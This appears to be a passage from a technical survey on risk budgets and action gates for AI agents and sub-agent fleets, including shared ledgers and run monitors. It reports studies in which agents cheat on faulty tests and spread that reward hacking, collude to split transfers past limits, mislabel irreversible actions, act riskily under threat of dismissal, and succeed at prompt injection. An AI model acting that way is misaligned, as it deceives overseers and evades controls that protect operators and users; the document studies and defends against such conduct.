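The same deletion can reach the gate in many forms. In one of Chen's tests, a command to delete a table arrived through a tool for sending raw database commands. The gate treated it as a general request to an outside system and set aside 230 units of capital, although a plain request to delete the table would have needed 1,000. With a budget of 500, the gate therefore allowed the deletion when it was sent as a raw command but blocked the plain request. Chen fixed this by making the gate read the command inside the request before deciding how much capital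 to set aside.

A risk estimate can also go out of date. A table may be empty when the gate estimates the risk of deleting it and hold 5,000 orders a minute later. Chen's gate therefore ties each permission to the exact action and to the data behind the estimate, and cancels the permission if either changes.

The system checks the hard rules before it charges an action to the risk budget, because even a full budget shouldn't permit a forbidden action. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents with limited permissions, in which budgets limit how much permitted work may run but never authorize the work itself.

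The agent also must not be able to influence the charges for its actions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a gate that looks up each action's type in a trusted registry, so an agent can't lower a charge by labeling a non-refundable transfer as refundable. If the registry can't identify an action, the gate applies the highest charge among the types it could be.

### Deducting first

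Agents can propose several actions at once. If the balance is 0.006 and two deployments are charged at 0.005 each, a gate that checks both before deducting either will let both pass, and the run will overspend by 0.004. Checking the balance, deducting the charge and permitting the action in one transaction prevents this. The first deployment reduces the balance to 0.001, so the gate refuses the second.

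That transaction covers only the gate's own records. The deployment happens on another computer, and either machine can crash at any moment. Deducting before the deployment is safer. If the gate deducts first and then crashes, the run may lose some budget on a deployment that never happened. If the deployment runs first and the gate crashes before the deduction, the run has taken a risk that the ledger doesn't show.

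After such a crash, it may be unclear whether the action took effect. *Agent libOS* releases the reserved amount only if there is proof that the request never started. Otherwise it marks the outcome as unknown, charges the maximum if it has no better measurement, and doesn't repeat the request automatically. A timeout or a missing reply doesn't count as proof, because the database may have carried out the command before the connection failed.

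Each retry needs its own charge because it is another chance to destroy the order records. Three attempts at 0.005 each add up to 0.015, and a budget of 0.01 covers only two. The second attempt may be riskier than the first because it may start from a half-finished deployment, so the gate should estimate its risk again instead of copying the old charge.

### Why a stop after a loss comes too late

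Stopping agents once their losses reach a limit is simpler than charging each action in advance, but it can let losses exceed the limit. Mohammadi simulated such a circuit breaker for 50 purchasing agents that shared a loss limit of $250,000. When losses were reported immediately, the total still ended at 1.03 times the limit, because the purchase that crossed the limit had already gone through. When reports were delayed by 50 time steps, the total reached 2.2 times the limit, or about $550,000. The buying rush lasted 50 steps, so the first reports arrived only as it was ending.

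A circuit breaker is even less useful for the shop's budget. However much risk the run has taken, the breaker doesn't trip until order records are lost, and that first loss is the harm event itself. Stopping then can prevent a second loss but can't keep the probability of the first within 1%.

### The Actuarial Action Interface

Chen's *Actuarial Action Interface* first quotes a reserve for the proposed action, meant to cover the loss the action could add compared with its safe default. It then sets that reserve aside and issues a permission, and executes the action if nothing relevant has changed. If the remaining capital is too small, it carries out the default or passes the request to a person.

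The gate first sorts every action into one of seven classes.

| Class | Example | Needs a reserve? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | No |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | No |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | No |
| Change to existing data | Update a row in a database | Yes |
| Irreversible deletion | Delete a table | Yes |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Yes |
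| Outside commitment | Send an email to a customer | Yes |

If a payment also binds someone outside the company, the gate classifies it as an outside commitment, because the company can't reverse the commitment alone. The cap on small payments stays the same however much capital remains. Otherwise, a gate with plenty of capital could classify large refunds as small payments.

Classes of action that need no reserve leave a loophole. In Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so a gate with 500 available blocked it. Ten $50 coupons needed no reserve, so the gate let the same $500 through. Chen closed the loophole by setting the reserve at 1.5 × (E − 50) once the running total, E, exceeds $50, so ten coupons also need 675.

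Even if it charges for the total, a gate that checks coupons one at a time would still issue seven before refusing the eighth, because seven add up to $350 and need 450. Chen's gate therefore calculates the charge for the whole bundle before issuing any coupons. This presumably requires the agent to propose them together, or the gate to identify the first coupon as part of a larger payment.

#### Which probability Chen spends

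As explained earlier, Chen's alpha-spending schedule spends the probability that a reserve is too small, not the probability of harm. Let L_s be the loss that the action at step s adds, and c_s its reserve. The schedule assumes that

P(L_s ≤ c_s, given the history) ≥ 1 − α_s

for every allowed action, with all the α_s adding up to at most α. By the union bound, every reserve is large enough with probability at least 1 − α. When that happens, the total added loss stays within the total reserves at every point in the run.

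The gate never sets aside more than its starting capital, so α also limits the probability of an added loss greater than that capital. This limit doesn't cover smaller losses or losses from the free classes. A coupon is its own safe default, so it adds no loss by Chen's definition.

In the main experiments, Chen divides α equally among the steps, giving each α/T, so the maximum number of steps, T, must be known in advance. With an α of 5% and a maximum of 100 steps, each step's reserve can have at most a 0.05% chance of being too small. Planning for 1,000 steps would lower this limit to 0.005%, so each reserve would have to cover rarer and probably larger losses. An inverse-square schedule would not require T, but later actions would need increasingly large reserves.

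The whole guarantee depends on the condition for each step, and Chen had not yet tested that condition on separate data. The tests so far cover parts of the software, such as the code that calculates the reserves.

#### Four environments

Chen measured how much capital the gate needs before it allows half of the agent's proposed actions that need a reserve. In three of the four environments, the measure weights these actions by class and size.

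| Environment | Source of the actions | Capital needed to allow half |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | A simulator with five cases | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 published runs of GPT-4o | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published runs of GPT-4o | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs of three models | 6,457 |

The retail and airline runs come from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents that use tools. The database figure is 22 times the refund figure. Chen attributes the spread to how hard it is to undo the worst actions in each environment, since a dropped table may be lost permanently while refunds are limited in size. That seems plausible, but the figures also depend on the losses Chen assigned to each action. Chen presents the ranking as a description of these four environments, not of whole industries.

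In the database runs, raising the capital from 6,250 to 6,500 units raised the average loss from $227 to $947. The gate allowed no destructive actions at the lower amount, but 53% of runs carried one out at the higher amount. Without the gate, the three models' average losses ranged from $988 to $1,226. Deleting a table needs a reserve of about 6,400 units, so the budget acts almost as an on-off threshold for that action.

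#### A live test with three models

The recorded runs couldn't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so Chen connected three models (GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini) to a real database through the gate. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up rows marked as out of date. Each model did each task five times at each setting.

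With a budget of 500 units, the gate prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. Without it, each run of the first task would have lost $1,350 and each run of the second would have lost $700. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because a gate with 500 units can't allow an action that needs thousands.

With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the needed table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed deleting it in the other three, though the gate would have allowed it. The gate enforced its budget correctly but still let through a deletion that should not have happened, because having enough budget to cover a loss does not show that the loss is unlikely.

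The models also differed in how often they tried again. After the first refusal with a budget of 500, GPT-5.4 mini made an average of 2.0 further proposals that needed a reserve in the table task, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4.1 mini. In the row task, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.2 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 2.4. Five runs per setting are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that an operator should expect repeated proposals and calculate a charge for every one.

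### A tail measure with a shared budget

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* prices an action by its worst likely results. For each proposed action, the system generates K = 200 possible outputs, gives each a cost, and sorts the costs from lowest to highest. It then takes a weighted average of the highest ones:

M = w_190 × c_190 + w_191 × c_191 + … + w_200 × c_200

Here c_k is the k-th lowest cost. The sum starts at 190 because the cutoff is 0.95 and 0.95 × 200 = 190. Each weight w_k is proportional to e^(k/200), and the weights sum to 1. If M exceeds the remaining budget, which starts at 20, the system rejects the action and tries others, for example up to three times. If those are all rejected too, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the run.

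Suppose 8 units of the risk budget remain and the worst 11 of 200 outputs have a weighted average risk of 9.5. The system rejects the action even if the average over all 200 is 1.

#### Results against attacks

The tests used three benchmarks and four main models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Agent Security Bench includes malicious instructions in the user's prompt (direct injection) and in material the agent reads (indirect injection), as well as backdoors that affect the agent's planning. AgentDojo also tests injected instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

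| Test | No defense | With the tail budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, direct injection, average of four models | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect injection, average of four models | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Agent Security Bench, planning backdoors, average of four models | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

On the third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 0.625 to 0.908. The defense didn't reduce ordinary task success in most of these tests, but it needed 2.34 times as much computation.

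The shared budget seems to matter. Direct injection succeeded in an average of 85.5% of cases without it, and in 78.9% when an ordinary average replaced the tail measure. Removing only the weights raised the rate to 62.5%, which is harder to explain because the largest weight is only 5% above the smallest, so M is already close to a plain average of the worst 11 costs.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* also reports a false-positive rate of 36.68% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. A false-positive rate is normally the share of harmless cases that a system wrongly flags as risky, but the paper gives a rate of 43.26% for the same model with no defense to flag anything. Both figures equal 100% minus the share of tasks completed, so they seem to count every failed task, whatever the cause.

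#### Why 20 units isn't a probability

Fixed rules and a language model's rating together determine how many risk points an action uses. The rules start with 0.5 points for a low-risk action, 2 for medium, 6 for high and 12 for critical. They multiply this by 0.8 if the action only reads data and by 2.2 if it is irreversible. They also add to the total for outside recipients, personal data and risky words in the tool's name.

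Under these rules alone, an irreversible critical action uses at least 26.4 points, more than the whole budget of 20. A low-risk read uses 0.4 points, so 50 reads would use up the budget. A tenth of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had more than 176 tool calls, and many of those sessions would probably run out of budget on harmless work.

This calculation doesn't measure how often an action with a given score causes harm. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* chose a budget of 20 by trying values from 5 to 10,000 and looking for a good balance between safety and useful work. A run that stays below 20 may be safer than one that reaches 40, but nobody can say whether its chance of losing order records is 0.1% or 10%.

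The deductions would be a problem even if the scores were accurate. The system checks M before the action but afterwards deducts only the score of the output that occurred. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of producing an output that scores 100 points and otherwise produces one that scores zero. If two of the 200 sampled outputs score 100, M is about 18.6 and the system allows the action. Usually it then deducts nothing, so, as with the developer's refund, the agent can take the same risk again with a full budget.

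### When the budget is empty

During a long run, the agent may propose a useful action that would exceed the remaining risk budget. The operator should decide in advance what happens then, because there will be pressure during the run to increase the budget.

Stopping is the simplest choice, and the agent takes no further actions that could cause harm. But it wastes the unfinished work and may leave the order records split between two tables unless the gate has reserved enough budget to finish or restore them. Someone also has to restart the task later, perhaps with a new budget that the operator must count toward the yearly limit.

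The gate can instead let the agent continue with actions that have a charge of zero. The shop's agent could still read code, run tests on a copy of the database and prepare a deployment for someone to review. This works best with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the agent can't reach the live records. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. If the sandbox is misconfigured, its zero charges would be wrong. The agent may also work for hours on changes it can't deploy. If the harm event is a data leak, reading can itself be harmful, so Chen's gate keeps a separate budget for reads.

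Asking a person for approval lets useful work continue, but a deployment's risk is still 0.005 unless the reviewer notices a problem. A run that exhausts its budget early could also produce hundreds of requests. In the earlier example of a 900-action run, the gate refused 399 edits and tests, and few people would read that many requests carefully.

Reports from users suggest that many don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran with automatic approval, sometimes because users had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give people enough information to judge the action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, identify this *approval fatigue* as a core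 weakness.

Sending a reviewer more requests can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With 125 coding actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that share to 42%. The pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan didn't test it on people.

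An attacker could exploit the same fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, but never under one that escalated 26%. Asking one well-prepared question about the rest of the job therefore seems better than asking about every edit separately.

If a person approves more risk, the ledger should record it as an exception. In Mohammadi's design, the approver creates a separate allowance and the gate charges the action to it, so the ordinary budget doesn't increase. In the simulation of purchasing agents, work nearly stopped after a buying rush had used up the budget. Allowing up to 50 exceptions in each period restored 93% of the later work and added $75,000 of approved exposure, or 30% of the original $250,000 limit.

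The same accounting works for the shop. If the operator permits up to 0.5% in exceptions on top of a 1% budget, the limit on harm for the run is 1.5%. An operator who has promised 1% could allow 0.8% for ordinary actions and keep 0.2% for exceptions. Without a cap on exceptions, the run has no overall limit, even if there is a good record of who exceeded the budget.

### If the agent can see the balance

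A low balance may change how the agent behaves. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied an ideal decision-maker that gains and loses money and must stop when it runs out. They proved that, under certain conditions, when it has little money it becomes cautious if many rounds remain but seeks risk if the end is near. With plenty of money, it picks the action with the best average result.

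One example is a choice between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player with $1 and one round left ends with $2 by choosing silver. Choosing gold leaves the player with either $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50, because the player can't lose more than the $1. If gold loses, someone else bears the other $9. With ten rounds left, silver is the better first choice because losing on gold would end the game immediately.

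Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models from 2024 and 2025 a three-round version of this game. The three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold when they had time to think and silver when prompted to answer quickly. The other two chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe these results as qualitative.

Unlike the player's money, which a winning gamble replenishes, a harm budget gets nothing back when a deployment turns out well. The gate also blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds the remaining budget. But an agent that is nearly out of budget might still choose a riskier action while the budget allows one, or look for a version of it whose risk the gate underestimates.

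Raising the penalty for a bad outcome may not prevent this, because a player with $1 can't pay more than $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the operator has to make safe alternatives more rewarding instead. For the shop's agent, that could mean counting a clear handover of unfinished work as a good result.

Two other studies give some reason to hide the balance. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested behaved in risky ways after learning that the company would dismiss them if it kept losing money. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that larger models attacked other agents more than 80% of the time when energy was extremely scarce in a simulated world. Both situations involve a threat to the agent, so they are only loosely comparable to a balance running low.

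The case for showing an agent its balance is that it can't plan around a limit it doesn't know. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave agents a running count of the tool calls they had left. With a budget of 10, these agents answered 12.8% of questions correctly, about the same as ordinary agents with a budget of 100, while making 40% fewer searches. With few calls left, they wrote more precise queries and followed the most promising leads. The shop's agent might combine two deployments into one if it knew its remaining budget covered only one.

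Agents don't always use such information well. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave models different budgets for looking up answers. GPT-5.4 rarely bought the expensive research that some tasks required, even when it could afford it. On tasks where cheap evidence was enough, a larger budget raised Gemini's use of expensive research from 1.4% to 19.4%. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent's capability correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with how well it judged its remaining budget, although training could improve this skill.

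An agent that can't see its remaining budget can still infer from repeated refusals that little is left. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent at the start what it can do within the budget, for example one deployment and unlimited work on the copy, and to explain each refusal without threatening to shut the agent down. Nobody seems to have tested this with a harm budget.

Anything the agent learns about its remaining risk budget becomes part of the history that its charges must account for. If the operator bases a charge of 0.005 on 600 harmless deployments, those deployments should include agents that knew they were almost out of budget.

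## Sub-agents and fleets drawing on one budget

Giving each agent its own 1% budget doesn't keep a job's total risk to 1% when the job uses several agents. Suppose the shop's agent hands parts of the checkout repair to five sub-agents, each with its own 1% budget. The probability that the six agents lose order records can then reach 6%. With a hundred agents whose failures are independent, it can reach 63%.

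Current products make such numbers easy to reach. One workflow in Claude Code can use dozens to hundreds of agents, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many sub-agents a run may create or how deeply they may be nested, although by default only three work at once. Sub-agents also tend to start with a lot of authority. OpenAI gives all of them the tools configured for the original request. In Claude Code, they inherit most of the main conversation's tools unless the developer restricts them, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

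Some products already let agents share a spending budget. Docker's *Budget* describes spending limits for the company's agent software. All agents assigned to a budget share one limit, because with separate allowances a run could spend N times the limit by starting N sub-agents. Docker checks the limit only between turns, so a run can exceed it by one turn. That is tolerable when the excess is a few cents of computing, but with a harm budget, the extra turn might delete the orders.

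Overspending happens in practice. *Token Budgets* catalogs 63 production incidents from 21 agent frameworks in which agents overran their cost budgets.

The operator could divide the 1% risk budget equally among the sub-agents, but nobody knows in advance how many there will be, and most will never do anything dangerous.

### Charging for authority

Many sub-agents only read code, look for causes and draft fixes. Wang's method, *Progressive Risk Vesting*, therefore separates creating a sub-agent from giving it authority to act. Every sub-agent starts in a sandbox where outside controls make the harm event impossible. There it can explore and create further sub-agents without using any of the risk budget. The gate deducts from the shared budget only on *activation*, when it allows a sub-agent to take an action or use a tool that could cause the harm.

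For the shop, five sub-agents might each write a fix in a copy of the repository. The main agent picks the best fix, and the gate charges 0.005 for deploying it. The other four sub-agents use computing time but no risk budget. If the gate gives a sub-agent the live database's password instead of approving a single action, the charge must cover everything the sub-agent could do with that password.

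The charge-sum bound applies to the whole tree of agents because it requires only that the charge for each activation be valid and that the charges sum to at most δ.

Charging on activation permits every plan that charging on creation permits. Suppose the gate reserves a charge for each sub-agent on creation, and the reservations add up to at most δ. The activated sub-agents are a subset of those created, so their charges also add up to at most δ. The plan's actions and risk are the same under either rule. Charging on activation also permits plans that charging on creation doesn't. With a 1% budget and a charge of 0.5% per sub-agent, charging on creation permits only two sub-agents, while charging on activation permits any number, provided at most two are activated.

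Wang's comparison assumes that the gate never returns a reservation, even when the main agent discards the sub-agent before it acts. The gate could validly return it, since that sub-agent never put the records at risk. If it did, the two rules would differ mainly in how many sub-agents can exist at once.

Wang simulated the gain with 200,000 episodes, using half to choose the number of candidates and half to measure the result. In each episode, a parent agent receives a noisy quality score for every candidate and activates the highest-scoring one. The budget is 0.05, an activation uses 0.01, and each candidate uses 0.004 in computing.

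Charging on creation allows at most five candidates, while charging on activation allows any number, and 14 was best. The average net utility, the chosen candidate's true quality minus a penalty for computing, was 0.737 with charging on activation and 0.697 with charging on creation. The extra candidates raised the average quality from about 0.717 to 0.793, but the penalty for the extra computing offset nearly half of that gain. The experiment used no language models, and a different penalty or amount of noise would change the result.

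### When authority spreads

An authorized agent may also request authority for its own sub-agents. Wang models this as a *branching process*, a mathematical model of how family lines grow or die out. Suppose each authorized agent creates m candidate sub-agents on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s. Each authorized agent then produces an average of R = m × s authorized sub-agents.

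Let p be the probability that an authorized agent causes harm, independently of the others, and let h be the probability that neither it nor any of its descendants does. For this, the agent itself must cause no harm, and neither may any branch below it. If the number of authorized children follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, then

h = (1 − p) × e^(R(h − 1))

The total probability of harm is 1 − h. The table gives Wang's results, except for the 0.45%, which follows from the same equation.

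| Average number authorized by each agent (R) | Total harm at p = 0.005 | Total harm at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When R is 0.6, the family has 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 authorized agents on average, so the total risk is about 2.5 times the risk of one agent. When R is 1.4, the family has a 51.10% chance of never dying out. An endless line of agents will eventually cause harm, however small each agent's risk is, so making every agent 500 times safer hardly helps. When R is exactly 1, the family always dies out but occasionally grows very large first, and making each agent 500 times safer reduces the total risk only about 22-fold.

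R depends on how many agents receive authority, so an agent can search widely in the sandbox. If each authorized agent creates three candidates, R stays below 1 as long as fewer than a third of those candidates receive authority. But if every sub-agent inherits a tool that can cause the harm, s is 1, and R exceeds 1 once agents create more than one sub-agent each on average.

A ledger stops the spread whatever the value of R. With a 1% budget and a charge of 0.005 per activation, the gate blocks the third activation. R indicates how soon the budget will run out. The average total charge fits within the budget δ only if R is at most 1 − r/δ, where r is the charge per activation. For the shop, that limit is 1 − 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. The ledger is still needed because a particular run can have far more activations than the average.

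The model can also be too optimistic because it assumes that agents fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that all the agents share a defect that is certain to cause harm, the total risk is at least 1%, even if the agents are otherwise perfectly safe.

### Passing budget to sub-agents

Agents may run on different machines that can't always reach a central ledger. Wang allows a parent agent to pass part of its balance to its sub-agents, as long as what it spends and hands over never adds up to more than it had. An agent with a balance of 1% could keep 0.5% for a deployment and give two sub-agents 0.25% each.

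Permissions alone don't keep sub-agents within a shared budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six limits, including one on irreversible effects, that can only shrink as authority passes from a user to an agent and on to its sub-agents. But *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that two sub-agents can hold the same narrow permission when the remaining budget only allows one of them to use it.

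Lost messages can also cause overspending. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a coordinator has a budget of two payments and allocates one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its allocation. B uses that allocation for another payment, and then A's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments, although the allocations never added up to more than two.

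Zhu and Wang's protocol prevents this with a rule like the one in *Agent libOS*. It frees the budget for A's payment only when there is proof that the payment didn't happen. The protocol stayed within budget in tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments. Zhu and Wang also prove that agents cut off from one another can't safely share an unallocated unit of budget, so each agent needs its own share beforehand to keep working while disconnected.

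A share reserved for one sub-agent may go unused while another runs out. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) divides a budget among several robots more efficiently by applying the same risk penalty to all of them and raising it until their total risk fits the budget, much as Ono and colleagues adjust the penalty λ for a single robot. As the penalty rises, robots that can reduce their risk with a short detour do so before those that would need a long one. But like the earlier planners, this method needs more detailed plans than coding agents usually have.

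The operator also has to decide which tasks share a ledger. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that limits how much data agents can see. A task and all its sub-agents share one ledger, but a second task started for the same user gets a new one. A harm budget with that rule would limit the risk from each task but not the total risk from all of a user's tasks.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

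Agents that never communicate can overspend together if they react to the same event. In Mohammadi's simulation of fifty purchasing agents, the buying rush began when a supplier's prices jumped, giving every agent a reason to buy immediately. Each agent handled one product line, could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and had a limit on how often it could buy. The company would tolerate up to $250,000 in losses that it couldn't recover through cancellations or other means.

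Every purchase was within its agent's limits, but the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 simulated runs. Losses averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance.

A shared ledger prevented this. Before each purchase, the gate deducted 52% of the price, an amount that the unrecoverable loss would exceed only 5% of the time. The average loss was 25% of the price, so when the ledger had used its full $250,000, real losses were typically about $120,000. The table shows what happened as the fleet grew and the company's tolerance stayed the same.

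| Number of agents | Losses with limits per agent only | Losses with a shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |

The ledger allowed all the routine purchases before the price jump but only 14% of the purchases during the rush. Doubling the budget would allow more of them, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

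The shared ledger also limited a deliberate attack. Colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into orders small enough to stay within each agent's limit. All of it went through without the ledger, but at most $459,000 did with the ledger in place, however finely the agents split the orders. Capping each agent at 5% of the shared budget reduced that maximum to $200,000.

Mohammadi proposes a hierarchy of ledgers, with one for each agent, one for each workflow (a group of agents working on the same job) and one for the company. The gate allows a purchase only if the balance in every ledger it draws on can cover it, and reserves the amount in all of them in one transaction. This keeps one workflow from using up the company's whole budget. In a test with a runaway workflow, another workflow completed 48% of its work with a single ledger and 89% with a workflow limit of 60% of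 the total budget. Workflow limits can add up to more than 100% because the company's ledger still enforces the total. But if a parent agent divides its balance among disconnected sub-agents, their shares can't add up to more than that balance, since no central ledger would catch the excess.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger enforces only the charges it receives. Mohammadi tested several ways for them to go wrong.

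| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges are half the correct amount | Losses exceed the tolerance in 32% of runs |
| Charges are four times the correct amount | Only 5% of the proposed spending goes through |
| Colluding agents label final transfers as refundable | Losses exceed the tolerance in 77% of runs |
| The event that starts the rush also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | Losses exceed the tolerance in 59% of runs |
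| Recovery falls, and the gate raises its charges five steps into a 50-step rush | Losses exceed the tolerance in 39% of runs |

An operator who is unsure how high to set charges should set them high, because charges that are too high soon become obvious when useful work stops, while charges that are too low may go unnoticed until the losses arrive. Raising charges after a rush begins helps only if the gate reacts almost at once. Mohammadi found no benefit with a delay of ten steps.

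Resetting the budget creates a different problem. When an attacker spread purchases over three budget periods, the resets let through 72% of the purchases. A single ledger for all three periods, capped at 1.5 times the tolerance, didn't reliably fix this, because it either blocked nearly everything or made no difference, depending on the setup.

Wang's and Mohammadi's evaluations are simulations that don't include a language model. Mohammadi chose the purchase sizes, the recovery rates and the length of the rush. A figure such as 59% therefore shows that shared triggers can make the accounting fail, but not how often this would happen in a real company.

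### Evidence that agents act alike

Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 public runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo to find out whether real agents do the same things at the same time. About 22% of the tool calls had outside effects, such as payments, refunds or deletions. When several agents in τ-bench attempted the same task, which of these effects occurred depended largely on the task and little on the agent. In AgentDojo, different agents doing different tasks read the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them then produced the same outside effect, and at least 48% did so for every instruction in the analysis.

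The τ-bench result isn't surprising, since agents given the same refund task should issue the same refund. The AgentDojo result is more worrying because the users had asked for different things. Both results show that agents' actions are correlated, but neither benchmark involves real losses, so we can't tell from them how strongly correlated the resulting losses would be.

Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty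 test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These results suggest that a charge based on agents working alone could be far too low for a team, although cheating on a test is different from destroying records. Refusing the bad action may also not be enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. A gate should probably keep refused commands out of any log that other agents read.

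Correlation between agents' failures also matters when one agent checks another. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 test jobs in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the jobs where at least one failed.

Suppose the shop's agent and its reviewer each fail on 5% of deployments. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of deployments. With a 90% overlap, both would fail on about 4.7%, so a charge that assumed independence would be 19 times too low. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model for the second agent reduced the correlation, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce it further. Li found almost no benefit from using different models in the two-stage security system, so operators should measure the overlap in their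 own system.

### Correlated risks in one ledger

Wang's bound holds no matter how strongly the agents' failures are correlated, but a shared trigger caused Mohammadi's ledger to fail in 59% of runs. These results are consistent because the two methods use different kinds of charges.

Unlike Wang's charges, Mohammadi's don't depend on history. In Mohammadi's simulation, the charge stayed at 52% of the price after prices jumped, although the average unrecoverable loss had risen to 75%. With a budget of $250,000, those charges allow about $481,000 in purchases. If the agents made all of them during the sudden wave of requests, the expected loss would be about $361,000, but the ledger would still show the company within its limit. Charges based on the full history would have risen, because that history includes the price jump and the wave of requests. If the gate can't detect whether such an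 event has happened, its charges have to account for the possibility.

The two ledgers also add up different quantities. Wang adds probabilities of harm, and by the union bound their sum is an upper bound on the probability of any harm, whatever the correlation. Mohammadi adds values at risk, and acknowledges that their sum can be less than the combined risk even when each value is correct.

The gate can lower later charges across a fleet by updating its risk estimates after each outcome, as it can for the agent that might have the wrong database. Suppose the web agency has 50 shops that redeploy whenever a payment library has a new release. One release in 100 is faulty, and deploying a faulty one has a 50% chance of destroying a shop's orders. Before anyone has tried a new release, each deployment has a risk of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the gate allows all 50 deployments at once, the charges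 total 0.25. This total is valid but 25 times too high, because all 50 shops deploy the same release and the true probability of any loss is about 0.01.

If the gate instead allows one deployment at a time and waits after each one long enough for any loss to show up, each harmless result makes it less likely that the release is faulty. The charge therefore falls from 0.005 for the first deployment to 0.0025 for the second and about 0.00001 for the tenth, and all 50 charges total about 0.01. If the release is faulty and the gate stops after the first loss, one shop loses its orders instead of about 25.

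## Testing a run while it is under way

Suppose the shop's agent has misread the bug report and is rewriting the wrong part of the checkout page. If its edits don't count against the risk budget, the gate may let it continue for hours. A separate monitor can check after every step whether the run is failing, and then stop the run or call a person. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each interim look in a trial adds another chance of a false positive. A false alarm can end a run that would have succeeded.

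### Betting that a run will fail

Suppose a *verifier*, a model that judges an agent's work, rates each step as good or poor. It rates 10% of steps as poor in runs that succeed and 30% in runs that fail. For simplicity, assume that the ratings within a run are independent.

Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets that the run is failing. Each poor rating triples the money, and each good rating multiplies it by 7/9. If the run is going to succeed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain anything, however long the run lasts. If the run is failing, the money tends to grow.

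The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20. This keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 1/20, or 5%, over the whole run. The proof is short:

1. Take only runs that will succeed, and let q be the probability that the wealth reaches $20 within the first n steps.
2. Have the bettor stop as soon as that happens and keep the money. Every bet was fair, so the average wealth after n steps is still $1.
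3. A share q of the bettors hold at least $20, and nobody holds less than zero. The average is therefore at least 20q.
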